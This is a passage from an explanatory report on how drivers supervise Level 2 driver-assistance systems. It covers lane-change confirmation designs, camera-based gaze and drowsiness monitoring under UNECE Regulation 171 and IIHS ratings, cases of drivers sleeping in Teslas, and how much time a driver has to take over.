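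A missed mirror check goes undetected under all three forms. They differ mainly in what happens if the driver does nothing (last column). The car stays in its lane under command and consent but pulls out under veto.

A driver who looks may still misjudge the situation. Three seconds before the wheel reaches the line, the fast car is still about 157 metres back. A car that far back would be harmless at 130 km/h, so the driver has to judge its speed as well as notice it. A second look just before the car crosses the line would help. If the driver has three seconds to veto the lane change, and takes one to notice and read the message and another to look in the mirror, only one second is left to judge the speed and reject the manoeuvre. Futurium's post asks whether a fixed three seconds is right at every speed and for every driver, including older ones.

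Each extra step a veto requires gives the driver another chance to fail. Suppose a driver checks the mirror nine times in ten and always judges correctly after looking. With a command, about one in ten dangerous lane changes would go ahead. With a veto, the driver must also notice the message and respond in time. If they do each of these nine times in ten, they stop only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the dangerous lane changes, and 27% go ahead. These figures are made up, but the veto does worse whenever drivers sometimes miss the message or respond too late. Missing a proposal is harmless if the car needs consent, because it stays in its lane, but a car that proceeds unless vetoed can crash if the driver misses the notice.

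### Tesla's confirmation setting

Tesla introduced all three forms in less than four years. When it launched automatic lane changes in October 2015, the driver started each one with the turn signal. In October 2018 it added Navigate on Autopilot, which suggested lane changes on highways and waited for the driver to confirm them with the stalk. In April 2019 it gave drivers in the United States a setting to turn off the confirmation. With confirmation off, the car announced each lane change and made it unless the driver cancelled.

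A month later, Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried the car with driver confirmation turned off. Its testers found that the car cut in too closely in front of others and was slow to react to vehicles approaching fast from behind. The weakness in the motorway example thus occurred on real roads, and the drivers had to notice and correct it.

The setting also changed what the driver was deciding. A driver who confirms a lane change approves one manoeuvre and can look at the gap in traffic first. The choice to turn confirmation off in a menu also leads back to a person, as the tracing condition requires, but it approves thousands of later lane changes before the driver can see whether a fast car is coming.

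### What drivers prefer and what IIHS rewards

American drivers seem to want control over automated lane changes. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that drivers in a national survey of more than 1,000 "overwhelmingly preferred" to start the lane changes themselves, though IIHS does not give the percentage. More than half said they would be at least somewhat likely to buy a car with some form of automated lane changing if price were no issue. Among those who preferred either driver-initiated or vehicle-initiated lane changes, most wanted a hands-on version.

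The survey is evidence of what drivers would accept, but it doesn't show what keeps them safe. Many respondents may never have used the feature, and preferences can change with experience. The Tesla driver in Indianapolis who gradually stopped keeping a hand near the wheel might also have grown tired of confirming lane changes.

IIHS has since made driver involvement part of its safety ratings. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) has only two ratings for lane changes. A car gets a "good" if it never changes lanes by itself or always requires the driver to initiate or confirm the change, and a "poor" if it can change lanes without any response from the driver.

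However, a "poor" for lane changes adds only five demerit points, compared with up to 30 for weak driver monitoring, and a car with nine points can still earn a good rating overall. IIHS also doesn't test this feature on the road. Its staff check the owner's manual or ask the manufacturer, so they can establish whether the car requires confirmation but not whether drivers look before giving it.

### Confirming with a glance

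IIHS accepts any deliberate action that is specific to the manoeuvre and that the car can't confuse with normal driving. Its examples are using the turn signal, pressing a button and glancing over the shoulder. All three earn the same rating, but a driver can press a button while looking at the display, whereas a glance over the shoulder at least points the eyes towards where a fast car would be.

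BMW built a similar idea into its 5 Series in 2023. On some motorways the car suggests a lane change, and the driver confirms it by looking at the door mirror. A camera in the cabin detects the glance. It is hard to skip the mirror check, because the same glance confirms the lane change.

A careful driver looks in the mirror to decide whether to change lanes, but a car that treats every such look as approval would start the manoeuvre before the driver had decided. If the driver then saw a fast car approaching, they would have to cancel a lane change they had never approved. Drivers also check their mirrors routinely, so the car could mistake an ordinary glance for approval, which is the kind of confusion IIHS wants to exclude. Designers could reduce the problem by accepting only a longer look, or one that comes soon after the car suggests a lane change.

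Looking also doesn't prove that the driver has seen anything. On the test track in Sweden, nearly everyone who hit the obstacle had their eyes on the road in the two seconds before the crash. A driver who has learnt that a glance at the mirror makes the car overtake may start glancing at it just to trigger the manoeuvre, without checking for traffic.

### Does confirming become a reflex?

The usual objection to confirmations is that people stop thinking about them. If a driver confirms twenty lane changes on a trip and every one goes well, they give the twenty-first less thought. The system's screening makes this worse, because the better its proposals are, the less often a driver who checks them finds anything wrong. Reliable automation had a similar effect in the 1993 experiment with the simulated aircraft.

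How much a driver's confirmation shows about the safety of a lane change depends on how reliably the driver checks first. Suppose a driver confirms every lane change when the next lane is clear, and refuses a dangerous one if they look in the mirror but confirms it if they don't. If they look nine times in ten, they confirm one dangerous lane change in ten, so a confirmation is ten times as likely when the lane is clear as when it isn't. If they look only one time in ten, they confirm nine dangerous lane changes in ten, and the ratio falls to about 1.1, which makes the confirmation almost no evidence that the lane is clear.

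The IIHS survey and ratings don't measure how often drivers look before they confirm a manoeuvre. The closest evidence from Level 2 cars comes from a Tesla driver in Nordhoff's interviews, who seems to have treated "the nudging" of the wheel as a chore. That driver was proving that their hands were on the wheel, not approving a manoeuvre, but the example shows how an input meant to show attention can stop being a sign of it.

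Hospital drug alerts offer an analogy. Software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and they can override the warning and prescribe anyway. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors had overridden between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible, because the software warned about too much, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may dismiss an important one in the same way.

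British railways offer a closer comparison with driving. When a train approaches a signal showing caution or danger, the same horn sounds in the cab, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button. On a busy line, a driver may press it many times an hour. Before the collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31 people, a driver acknowledged the warning for a red signal and carried on. The signal was hard to see and the driver's training had been poor, so pressing the button by reflex was at most part of the cause. But the case shows that a person can acknowledge a warning without taking in what it is about.

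These analogies may exaggerate the problem for cars. Doctors and train drivers were responding to warnings, many of which required no further action, while a driver who confirms a lane change starts a movement that could kill them. British learners also practise "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" until it is automatic, so for many people moving the stalk may itself prompt a look in the mirror, as a touchscreen button would not. If confirming is going to become a reflex anyway, there is a case for using the stalk, because it is already part of a good habit. An experiment could test this by having the car propose a few dangerous manoeuvres among many safe ones and recording where drivers look before they confirm with a stalk, a button or a glance.

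Extra inputs also have drawbacks. According to a proposal to amend Regulation No. 79, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requiring a second deliberate action to switch on the lane-change function when entering a suitable road confused drivers and put most of them off using it. The proposal was not about confirming each lane change, but drivers who find those confirmations a nuisance may turn them off, as many Tesla owners could from 2019.

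### Who decided?

Defenders of confirmation can accept much of this and still say that confirmation establishes who made the decision. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, questions whether it is fair to hold drivers responsible as the car makes more of the manoeuvres itself. Under the rules for Level 2, the driver is responsible for a lane change even if they neither requested nor approved it. Mütze wants regulators to prohibit such lane changes until scientists agree that they are safe. He makes an exception for emergencies, such as steering an unresponsive driver's car to the hard shoulder, where asking for confirmation would defeat the purpose.

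When a driver commands or confirms a lane change, investigators can at least trace it to a human act. It is then fair to hold the driver answerable if they had a real opportunity to check the road and chose not to take it. It is less fair if they have learned from thousands of trips in the car that checking is pointless, or if the fast car was too far back to judge. Elish's warning applies here, because a reflexive tap on the stalk leaves the same record as a careful decision.

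On balance, the case for consent over veto depends more on what happens when the driver does nothing than on the attention that confirming requires. A driver who has fallen asleep or missed the message doesn't confirm, so the car stays in its lane. This advantage holds even if drivers mostly confirm by reflex, as long as they have to be awake to do it. Command is better still, because the driver's reason for changing lanes has to come from the traffic rather than the display.

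All three forms of approval concern manoeuvres that the car is about to make. On the Swedish test track, the car should have steered around an obstacle and didn't. When a car plans no manoeuvre, the driver gets no request to approve one.

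## Cameras that watch the driver, and the warnings they trigger

Many cars now have a cabin camera that can detect when the driver has stopped watching the road, so the car can warn them even when it has no manoeuvre for them to approve. The direction of a driver's gaze is better evidence of supervision than a hand on the wheel or a tap on the stalk, and most drivers respond to the warnings. But no camera can show directly whether the driver has understood the traffic, and drivers can learn to avoid the warnings without paying more attention.

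### How a camera estimates gaze

The camera usually sits on the steering column, in the instrument panel or near the rear-view mirror. In many cars, small lamps next to it shine invisible near-infrared light on the driver's face so that the camera also works in the dark. Software finds the face in each image and locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It fits these points to a three-dimensional model of a head to estimate which way the head is facing.

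The software can estimate which way the eye is pointing by comparing the position of the pupil with the lamp's reflection on the front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves more than the reflection, so the gap between them indicates the eye's direction. The software combines this with the position of the head to get a line of sight, then works out whether that line meets the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap.

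Head position is a less reliable sign of attention than gaze, because a driver can read a phone in their lap by lowering only their eyes. In the original text of Regulation No. 171, UNECE therefore requires the system to detect gaze. The system may also use head posture if it can't determine the gaze, or if head posture shows inattention sooner. Sunglasses that block infrared light, a low cap or a hand in front of the face can hide the eyes. The system must not take the car out of its lane while it can't determine whether the driver is looking.

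Even a good estimate of the driver's gaze direction can plausibly be off by three degrees in a moving car, or about 2.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The camera can therefore distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone, but often not a glance at a cyclist from one at the parked van beside them.

### From glances to a judgement of inattention

The software also needs a definition of which gaze directions count as watching the road. UNECE lets the manufacturer specify the areas and when each one is relevant. The simplest algorithm starts a timer when the driver's gaze leaves these areas and resets it when the gaze returns.

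A timer misses drivers who look away often but briefly. Someone typing a message might repeatedly look at the phone for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second, which means they watch the road only a quarter of the time.

Software can catch this by adding up glances over a moving window. A US patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), gives an example with a four-second window, which counts as inattentive if the driver looks ahead for less than 30% of it, or 1.2 seconds. The texting driver looks ahead for one second. The method flags drivers if their windows are inattentive more than 3% of the time over both the last six minutes and the last half-hour. Since 3% of half an hour is 54 seconds, one minute of texting is enough to flag the driver.

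UNECE also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road. It suggests requiring the driver to look back at the road for longer or issuing an eyes-on request immediately, but gives no figures.

### Detecting drowsiness

The eyelids are a better indicator of sleepiness than the direction of gaze. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupils. *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023) reports that Tesla's drowsiness warning uses yawns and blinks.

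Drivers' eyes seem to contain useful information about crash risk. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, describes research in which people judged drowsiness from video of drivers' eyes. They found drowsiness in about 9% of 701 crashes and about 1.57% of ordinary driving, so it was nearly six times as common just before a crash.

The same figures show why a car can't warn at every sign of tiredness. If a detector caught 90% of drowsy minutes and wrongly flagged 5% of alert ones, then in 10,000 minutes of driving it would catch 141 of about 157 drowsy minutes but also flag 492 alert ones. Nearly four in five warnings would be false. A manufacturer can reduce these false alarms by making the detector wait for clearer signs, but the warning then comes later, when the driver is closer to sleep.

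UNECE requires the system to have a way to assess whether a driver who gives no input for a long time is disengaged. It gives checking for drowsiness as an example but does not set a threshold for it.

### The warning sequence in Regulation No. 171

UNECE sets time limits for each step of the response to a driver who keeps looking away. The table shows the latest time the original text allows for each step, and how far a car at 130 km/h has travelled by then. The limits apply above 10 km/h. Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip to a later step.

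| Step | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request, normally on the display and with a sound or vibration | 5 s | 180 m |
| More intense eyes-on request, always with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 290 m |
| Order to take control immediately | 13 s | 470 m |
| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 650 m |

A driver can end an eyes-on request just by looking back at the road. An order to take control is harder to satisfy by reflex, because the driver has to steer without assistance and, if instructed, control the speed too.

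If the driver still doesn't respond and the car brakes at, say, 3 m/s², it needs another 12 seconds and about 220 metres to stop. By then it would have travelled nearly 900 metres since the driver last looked at the road.

The first five seconds of reading a phone matter most because, as with the hands-on request, a driver could miss a hazard and crash before the eyes-on request was due. In the American 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, looking away for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those people were driving by hand, and a Level 2 car would have dealt with some of the hazards. Still, five seconds is a long time to let a driver look away when their job is to catch what the car misses.

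In 2026 the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that both the first alert and later ones use more than one kind of signal and come at intervals that minimise the time drivers spend looking away. But shorter intervals can also mean warning drivers who look away for good reasons, such as checking on a child who is choking in the back seat, and people may start to ignore warnings that come too readily.

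UNECE requires manufacturers to lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip only if prolonged inattention has made the car start to stop itself more than once. A driver who ignores every warning on one occasion may therefore be able to switch the system back on.

### What 200 milliseconds can show

A driver who looks back at the road counts as re-engaged after a "sufficient duration", which depends on the situation but must be at least 200 milliseconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers about seven metres in that time. The minimum stops the system from counting a gaze that merely sweeps across the windscreen on its way from the phone to the side window. People typically rest their eyes on one point for 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the minimum is roughly the length of one brief look.

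A 0.2-second glance may be enough to notice a row of brake lights, but not to check the lane ahead, both mirrors and a lorry about to pull out. If a manufacturer used only the minimum figures, a driver could repeatedly look at a film for 4.8 seconds and the road for 0.2 seconds without ever getting an eyes-on request, and would be watching the road 4% of the time. The requirement to deal with repeated short glances should prevent this extreme case, but its effect depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the approval authority accepts.

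A longer minimum would help with some of this, but a driver who had looked up and was already following the traffic would also hear the warning for longer, which could be distracting.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Requiring drivers to look at the road for a minimum time can't ensure that they understand what they see. A driver may look straight at a stationary car without registering that it isn't moving, or may realise this and assume that their own car will brake. In both cases, the camera gives the same reading as it would for a driver who is about to steer. In experiments by Victor and colleagues, drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, even after instructions and reminders.

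UNECE says driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", but a camera might detect it indirectly. People who are deep in thought tend to stare straight ahead and check their mirrors less, so a camera that tracks their eye movements over several minutes might detect that their mind is wandering, even if no single glance reveals it.

### Three patterns before a crash

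Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, tested this idea with recordings of 54 drivers from the Swedish experiments. They wanted to know whether a driver's behaviour during the half-hour before the obstacle appeared could predict who would hit it. Three patterns went with a higher risk of crashing:

- The driver spent little time looking at the road ahead.
- The driver's gaze was unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.
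- The driver took a long time to look back after an attention reminder.

The first and second describe different drivers, so they don't contradict each other. One driver may be looking away from the road, while another watches it but is thinking about something else. An ordinary eyes-on system would warn the driver who is looking away and classify the other as attentive.

The patent application describes rules based on the same three patterns. A driver counts as staring if they look ahead for more than 92% of a one-minute window, which leaves less than five seconds for mirrors, signs and the dashboard. The rule flags the driver if such windows make up more than 38% of both the last six minutes and the last half-hour. A driver counts as slow if they take more than 0.9 seconds on average to respond to alerts. The rule for looking away caught the texting driver.

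The application reports the accuracy of each rule as a set of ratios. These fit a group of 54 drivers, the size of Tivesten and colleagues' sample, of whom 21 crashed. Converting the ratios into numbers of drivers gives this table:

| Rule | Flagged and crashed | Flagged but did not crash | Crashed without being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away too much | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Responds slowly to alerts | 7 | 0 | 14 |
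| Stares ahead | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Together the rules flagged 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed and only four of the 33 who didn't. Used alone, a rule about looking away would have missed nine of the crashes. This suggests that a camera can detect something about a driver's state of mind, even though it measures only the eyes.

Tivesten and colleagues, who all worked at Volvo, say the algorithm can run in real time in any car with an eye tracker. The computing is simple enough for that, but its accuracy on the road is more doubtful, because the table covers the same drivers whose behaviour the rules are meant to explain. With 54 people and several adjustable thresholds, some of the fit is probably luck, and the rules would do worse with new drivers, other cars and other kinds of emergency.

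Drivers at high risk may also be rarer on ordinary roads than in this sample, where 39% crashed. If only one driver in twenty were at high risk and the error rates stayed the same, about seven in ten flags would be wrong. The rules also use half an hour of driving, which is longer than many trips. A careful driver may have good reason to stare ahead on a straight, empty motorway or in fog.

Stopping a driver because of a statistical pattern would be hard to defend, but a mild response to a flag could be worth having even if it often went to the wrong person. Tivesten and colleagues suggest feedback such as reducing the system's performance or turning it off. More unusually, the patent application proposes letting the car wander more from side to side within its lane, so that it appears less capable and the driver expects less of it.

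This might work, since people in the 1993 aircraft simulation monitored erratic automation better than reliable automation. But it deliberately makes the steering worse, and a driver who doesn't know why may think the car is faulty. A carmaker would have to show that drivers then step in sooner when they need to, and that the wandering doesn't unsettle other road users.

### How 14 systems scored

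Products on sale use simpler methods, and most of those IIHS has rated did badly. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rated 14 systems. Only Teammate, in the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable; two were marginal and eleven were poor.

IIHS engineers tested the monitoring by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, and having the driver look down and let go of the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The system should refuse to start in these conditions, or give an alert if it is already on. For a good score on reminders, a system has to give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then add a third kind or start slowing the car before 20 seconds have passed. If the driver never responds, the car should start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent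 the driver from using the system again for the rest of the trip.

These limits are looser than UNECE's, which require the car to issue an eyes-on request after 5 seconds and begin stopping after 18. IIHS is stricter about lockouts, because it expects one after the driver fails to respond once.

The table counts the scores that IIHS gave for these three tasks and overall.

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
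|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 540 metres. The Mercedes C-Class had no driver-monitoring camera. Three systems took no emergency action however long the driver ignored the alerts.

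The overall ratings cover more than how well a system keeps the driver attentive. Both Ford systems scored best for monitoring and earned good marks for reminders, but they were rated poor overall, partly because they did badly in a separate category for seat belts and other safety features. Their monitoring also did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Tesla software that IIHS tested predates a December 2023 recall meant to improve driver attention. IIHS's table still listed only the same 14 systems at the start of 2026, and IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings in its news from May to October. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has scored driver engagement separately from how well a system drives. In 2020, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for vehicle assistance but only 36 for keeping the driver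 engaged.

Newer ratings of this kind would still show only how a system reacts to a staged lapse, not whether the warnings make real drivers watch more carefully.

### Drivers filmed asleep

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 from that year, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Yet sleeping drivers should be the easiest for a camera to detect, because their eyes stay shut.

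*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the drivers as asleep "or otherwise distracted", so some of the videos may not show sleep. Popa also mentions 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the system is running, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

Some of these drivers may have hidden their eyes from the camera. Popa lists sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owners propped in front of the lens. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* also mentions a folded banknote placed over the camera. In other cases the system may have been too slow to recognise sleep or have woken the driver after the filming stopped. *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Fedore, 2026) quotes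 Eric Secrist, a Tesla driver from Wyoming, who said the car "sees you dozing off, and it does wake you up".

The videos can't show how often the monitoring fails. They exclude drivers whom the car woke within seconds, since there was little to film, and sleepers whom nobody noticed. The larger number in 2026 may reflect more cars with the system, or more people looking out for such drivers. The videos do suggest that a sleeping driver can sometimes defeat or outlast the camera, even though it should be able to detect sleep without knowing what the driver is thinking. Reports continued into the autumn, when *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of instances in the United States and Canada.

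In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the videos. He asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, had tested Tesla's camera with sunglasses, hats and an obstructed lens. He also asked what findings would lead it to order a recall, and requested an answer by 30 September.

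Tesla says both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving need a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. But many owners say the cars let them take their hands off for long periods.

Raja Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly began showing drivers in 2025: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD [Full Self-Driving]". He thinks it encourages people to use the system just when they are less able to supervise it, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

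NHTSA had raised the same concern with Tesla a year earlier. In an e-mail sent before the end of September 2025, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, warned that the function could promote the system to drowsy drivers, encourage overreliance and imply that the car could operate safely without continuous monitoring. She asked Tesla to explain how this fitted with the instructions in its own manuals to keep hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

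A driver who is already drifting out of the lane may be safer if the car steers, at least for the minutes it takes to reach a place to stop. But the message tells the driver to stay focused, not to stop, and the experiments with reaction tests suggest that supervising can bring out sleepiness that driving by hand masks. A tired driver would have a duller job and still need to do it well. A warning that directed the driver to the next rest area, and offered help with steering only until then, would keep most of the benefit.

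### A month with Autopilot's reminders

Most drivers respond to the reminders and drive on rather than trying to sleep or cover the camera. Over time, they learn how the reminders work. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab studied this by lending 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used Autopilot or a similar system.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only through the force on the steering wheel, not with a camera. If it detected no hands for a short while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could end the reminder by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. Otherwise the alerts escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

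The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They responded within about three seconds on average, and fewer than 2% of the warnings (72) escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, which disables the system for the rest of the trip. Twelve of the lockouts involved the same person, so the penalty evidently did little to deter that driver.

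Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore fell by about 70%, as drivers became much better at ending reminders before they escalated.

Video from the cabin also showed that the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel from 10 seconds before an alert to 10 seconds after it. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had ended. IIHS's president, David Harkey, blamed how the system trains drivers. If people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, he said, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

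About half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the sensor hadn't registered enough force. Someone who gets a false alarm every few miles has good reason to learn to end it quickly, and doing so doesn't mean they're inattentive. The faster responses are therefore less worrying than they first appear, but the false alarms don't explain why the drivers looked away more.

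With only 14 people, one unusual driver can also shift the averages. The person with 12 lockouts accounted for at least a sixth of all escalations, so the 64% fall may depend partly on when those lockouts happened. The results on looking away cover only the seconds around alerts, so they can't show how attentive the drivers were over the whole month.

### Better attention or better compliance?

These drivers needed more reminders and disengaged sooner afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if the reminders had made them more attentive. Their faster responses therefore look mainly like better compliance. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into more attentive driving.

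Camera-based warnings should work better than those from a torque sensor, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message but can't satisfy an eyes-on request without looking up. A driver who looks up is doing at least part of what the warning is meant to achieve, and has some chance of seeing a torn tyre in the lane. But drivers could still learn the timing. Someone who knows that the request comes after five seconds can look up after four, and the system will record no lapse.

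By the counts in the table above, all seven Swedish drivers who were slow to respond to alerts crashed, so a slow response was a strong sign that a driver would crash. But 14 of the 47 who responded promptly (30%) also crashed, so a quick response was only weak evidence that the driver would step in when the car didn't.

Those drivers had used the system for only half an hour. The Autopilot drivers show that after a month of practice, even inattentive people may respond quickly, which would make response time a poorer guide to who is at risk. A carmaker that used response time to predict crashes would have to account for how long each driver had owned the car.

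Designers could make compliance harder to fake by counting all reminders, including those the driver answers. If only escalations are penalised, a driver who answers every reminder within three seconds is never locked out, however many they trigger. Drivers would have a reason to avoid triggering reminders if the car penalised frequent ones, for example by shortening the time before the next one or ending hands-free mode for the trip. The sensors would have to be accurate first, because a driver with a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road should not lose the system over false alarms.

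## Stepping in on time, and steering together with the system

A monitoring camera can prompt a driver to look up, but the driver still has to brake or steer before the car reaches an obstacle. Even an attentive driver may have too little time, or the car may not respond to the controls. People supervising a car also tend to act later than people driving by hand, even when they look at the danger just as early. One proposed remedy is for the driver and the system to steer together, so that the driver needs to make only a small correction to step in.

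### How much time a driver has

Suppose a car is doing 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, when the car in front swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, as in the Swedish test-track experiments. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 m/s². With the speed v in metres per second, the car needs this distance to stop:

braking distance = v² ÷ (2 × 7)

At 70 km/h this comes to 27 metres. The car covers the other 33 metres in 1.7 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice the obstacle, decide that the car won't deal with it, and start braking.

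At 130 km/h the braking distance is 93 metres, so a driver who first sees an obstacle 60 metres away can't stop in time. Even if the brakes came on at once, the car would hit it at about 78 km/h.

| | 70 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in one second | 19 m | 36 m |
| Braking distance at 7 m/s² | 27 m | 93 m |
| Time to notice, decide and begin, with the obstacle 60 m away | 1.7 s | None |
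| Distance at which the driver would have 1.7 s | 60 m | 154 m |

A small delay in braking makes a large difference to the impact speed. At 70 km/h, a driver who starts braking half a second too late hits the obstacle at 42 km/h, and one who starts a full second too late hits it at 59 km/h.

Steering around the obstacle can take less time. In a hard swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a car moves two metres to the side in about 0.9 seconds at any speed. That leaves the driver 2.2 seconds to start steering at 70 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 130 km/h. The estimate fits the test-track results, where everyone who avoided the obstacle had started steering at least a second before reaching it. But the driver needs free space to steer into, and a hard swerve at 130 km/h can itself cause a crash.

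Automatic emergency braking may also step in. UNECE requires it in every car approved under Regulation No. 171, and the Level 2 system must not suppress it. But a driver can't safely wait for it. UNECE treats a collision as imminent once avoiding it takes braking of at least 5 m/s². At 70 km/h, that point is 38 metres from the obstacle. If emergency braking were due then and didn't come, the driver would have about half a second left to start braking at 7 m/s² to avoid the collision.

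Drivers also use some of the 1.7 seconds to get into position. Pipkorn (2022) points out in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that the longer a driver spends preparing to act, the less time remains for the action. Someone driving manually already has a foot near the pedals and both eyes on the traffic. fka describes taking the feet off the pedals as common with Level 2, so even a driver holding the wheel may have to find the brake first.

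### Seeing the danger early and acting late

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) treated looking at a hazard and acting on it separately. Forty-eight regular drivers each made four trips of about nine minutes along a city street in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. They made one daylight trip and one night trip driving by hand, and one of each supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. The system kept to its lane and the 30 mph limit. The researchers told the drivers that it could not detect or respond to hazards.

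Each trip included three real hazards: a pedestrian crossing from the left, another crossing from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the driver's path. Three other events began the same way, but the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

Eye-tracking glasses showed no significant difference in how early drivers first looked at the real hazards, but drivers did differ in when they first braked or steered. The table shows the estimated average time of that first response, measured from the moment the hazard became real.

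| | Driving by hand | Hands-off Level 2 | Delay with Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres per second. The pedestrian from the left stepped out when the car was two seconds away, so the delay used up nearly half the available time.

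People driving by hand also reacted more often to pedestrians who then stayed on the kerb. After dark, their odds of reacting to the pedestrian on the right were about 14 times as high as with Level 2, although the margin of error is wide (3.5 to 55 times). Those reactions turned out to be unnecessary, but slowing down for a pedestrian who might step out gives the driver more time to respond if it happens.

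Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the delay. Lee and colleagues told drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, which discourages stepping in on a suspicion. They also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction, so some ordinary steering by people driving by hand may have counted as an early response. On the other hand, incidents happened about once a minute, and drivers knew that the car would not respond to them. Owners who have gone months without an incident could well be slower.

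The experiment had no hands-on version of Level 2, so it can't show how much of the delay comes from driving hands-off. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. By contrast, fka found no such delay when the car monitored the driver's eyes.

### When the gap keeps closing after a takeover

On real roads, a takeover often starts while the car is still closing in on the one in front. Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the system disengages and the 10 seconds after, and combines video of the road with records of the pedals, the steering and the system's state.

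Most drivers braked or steered before the system disengaged, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off, so the driver's action naturally comes first.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five seconds before. Across takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. When the car was closing in, it typically took about 2.1 seconds for it to stop doing so or for the time to collision to return to its earlier level. They estimated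 that in about a quarter of these cases, neither had happened after five seconds.

A shrinking margin doesn't necessarily mean that the driver braked too little. While the gap is closing, the time to collision changes each second by

−1 + (gap × relative braking) ÷ (closing speed)²

where relative braking is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the one ahead. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. It starts to rise only if relative braking exceeds 10² ÷ 30 = 3.3 m/s². Yet relative braking of 2 m/s² would be enough to avoid a crash, with five metres to spare. A driver who brakes that gently is safe, provided the car ahead does nothing unexpected, but the time to collision still falls at first.

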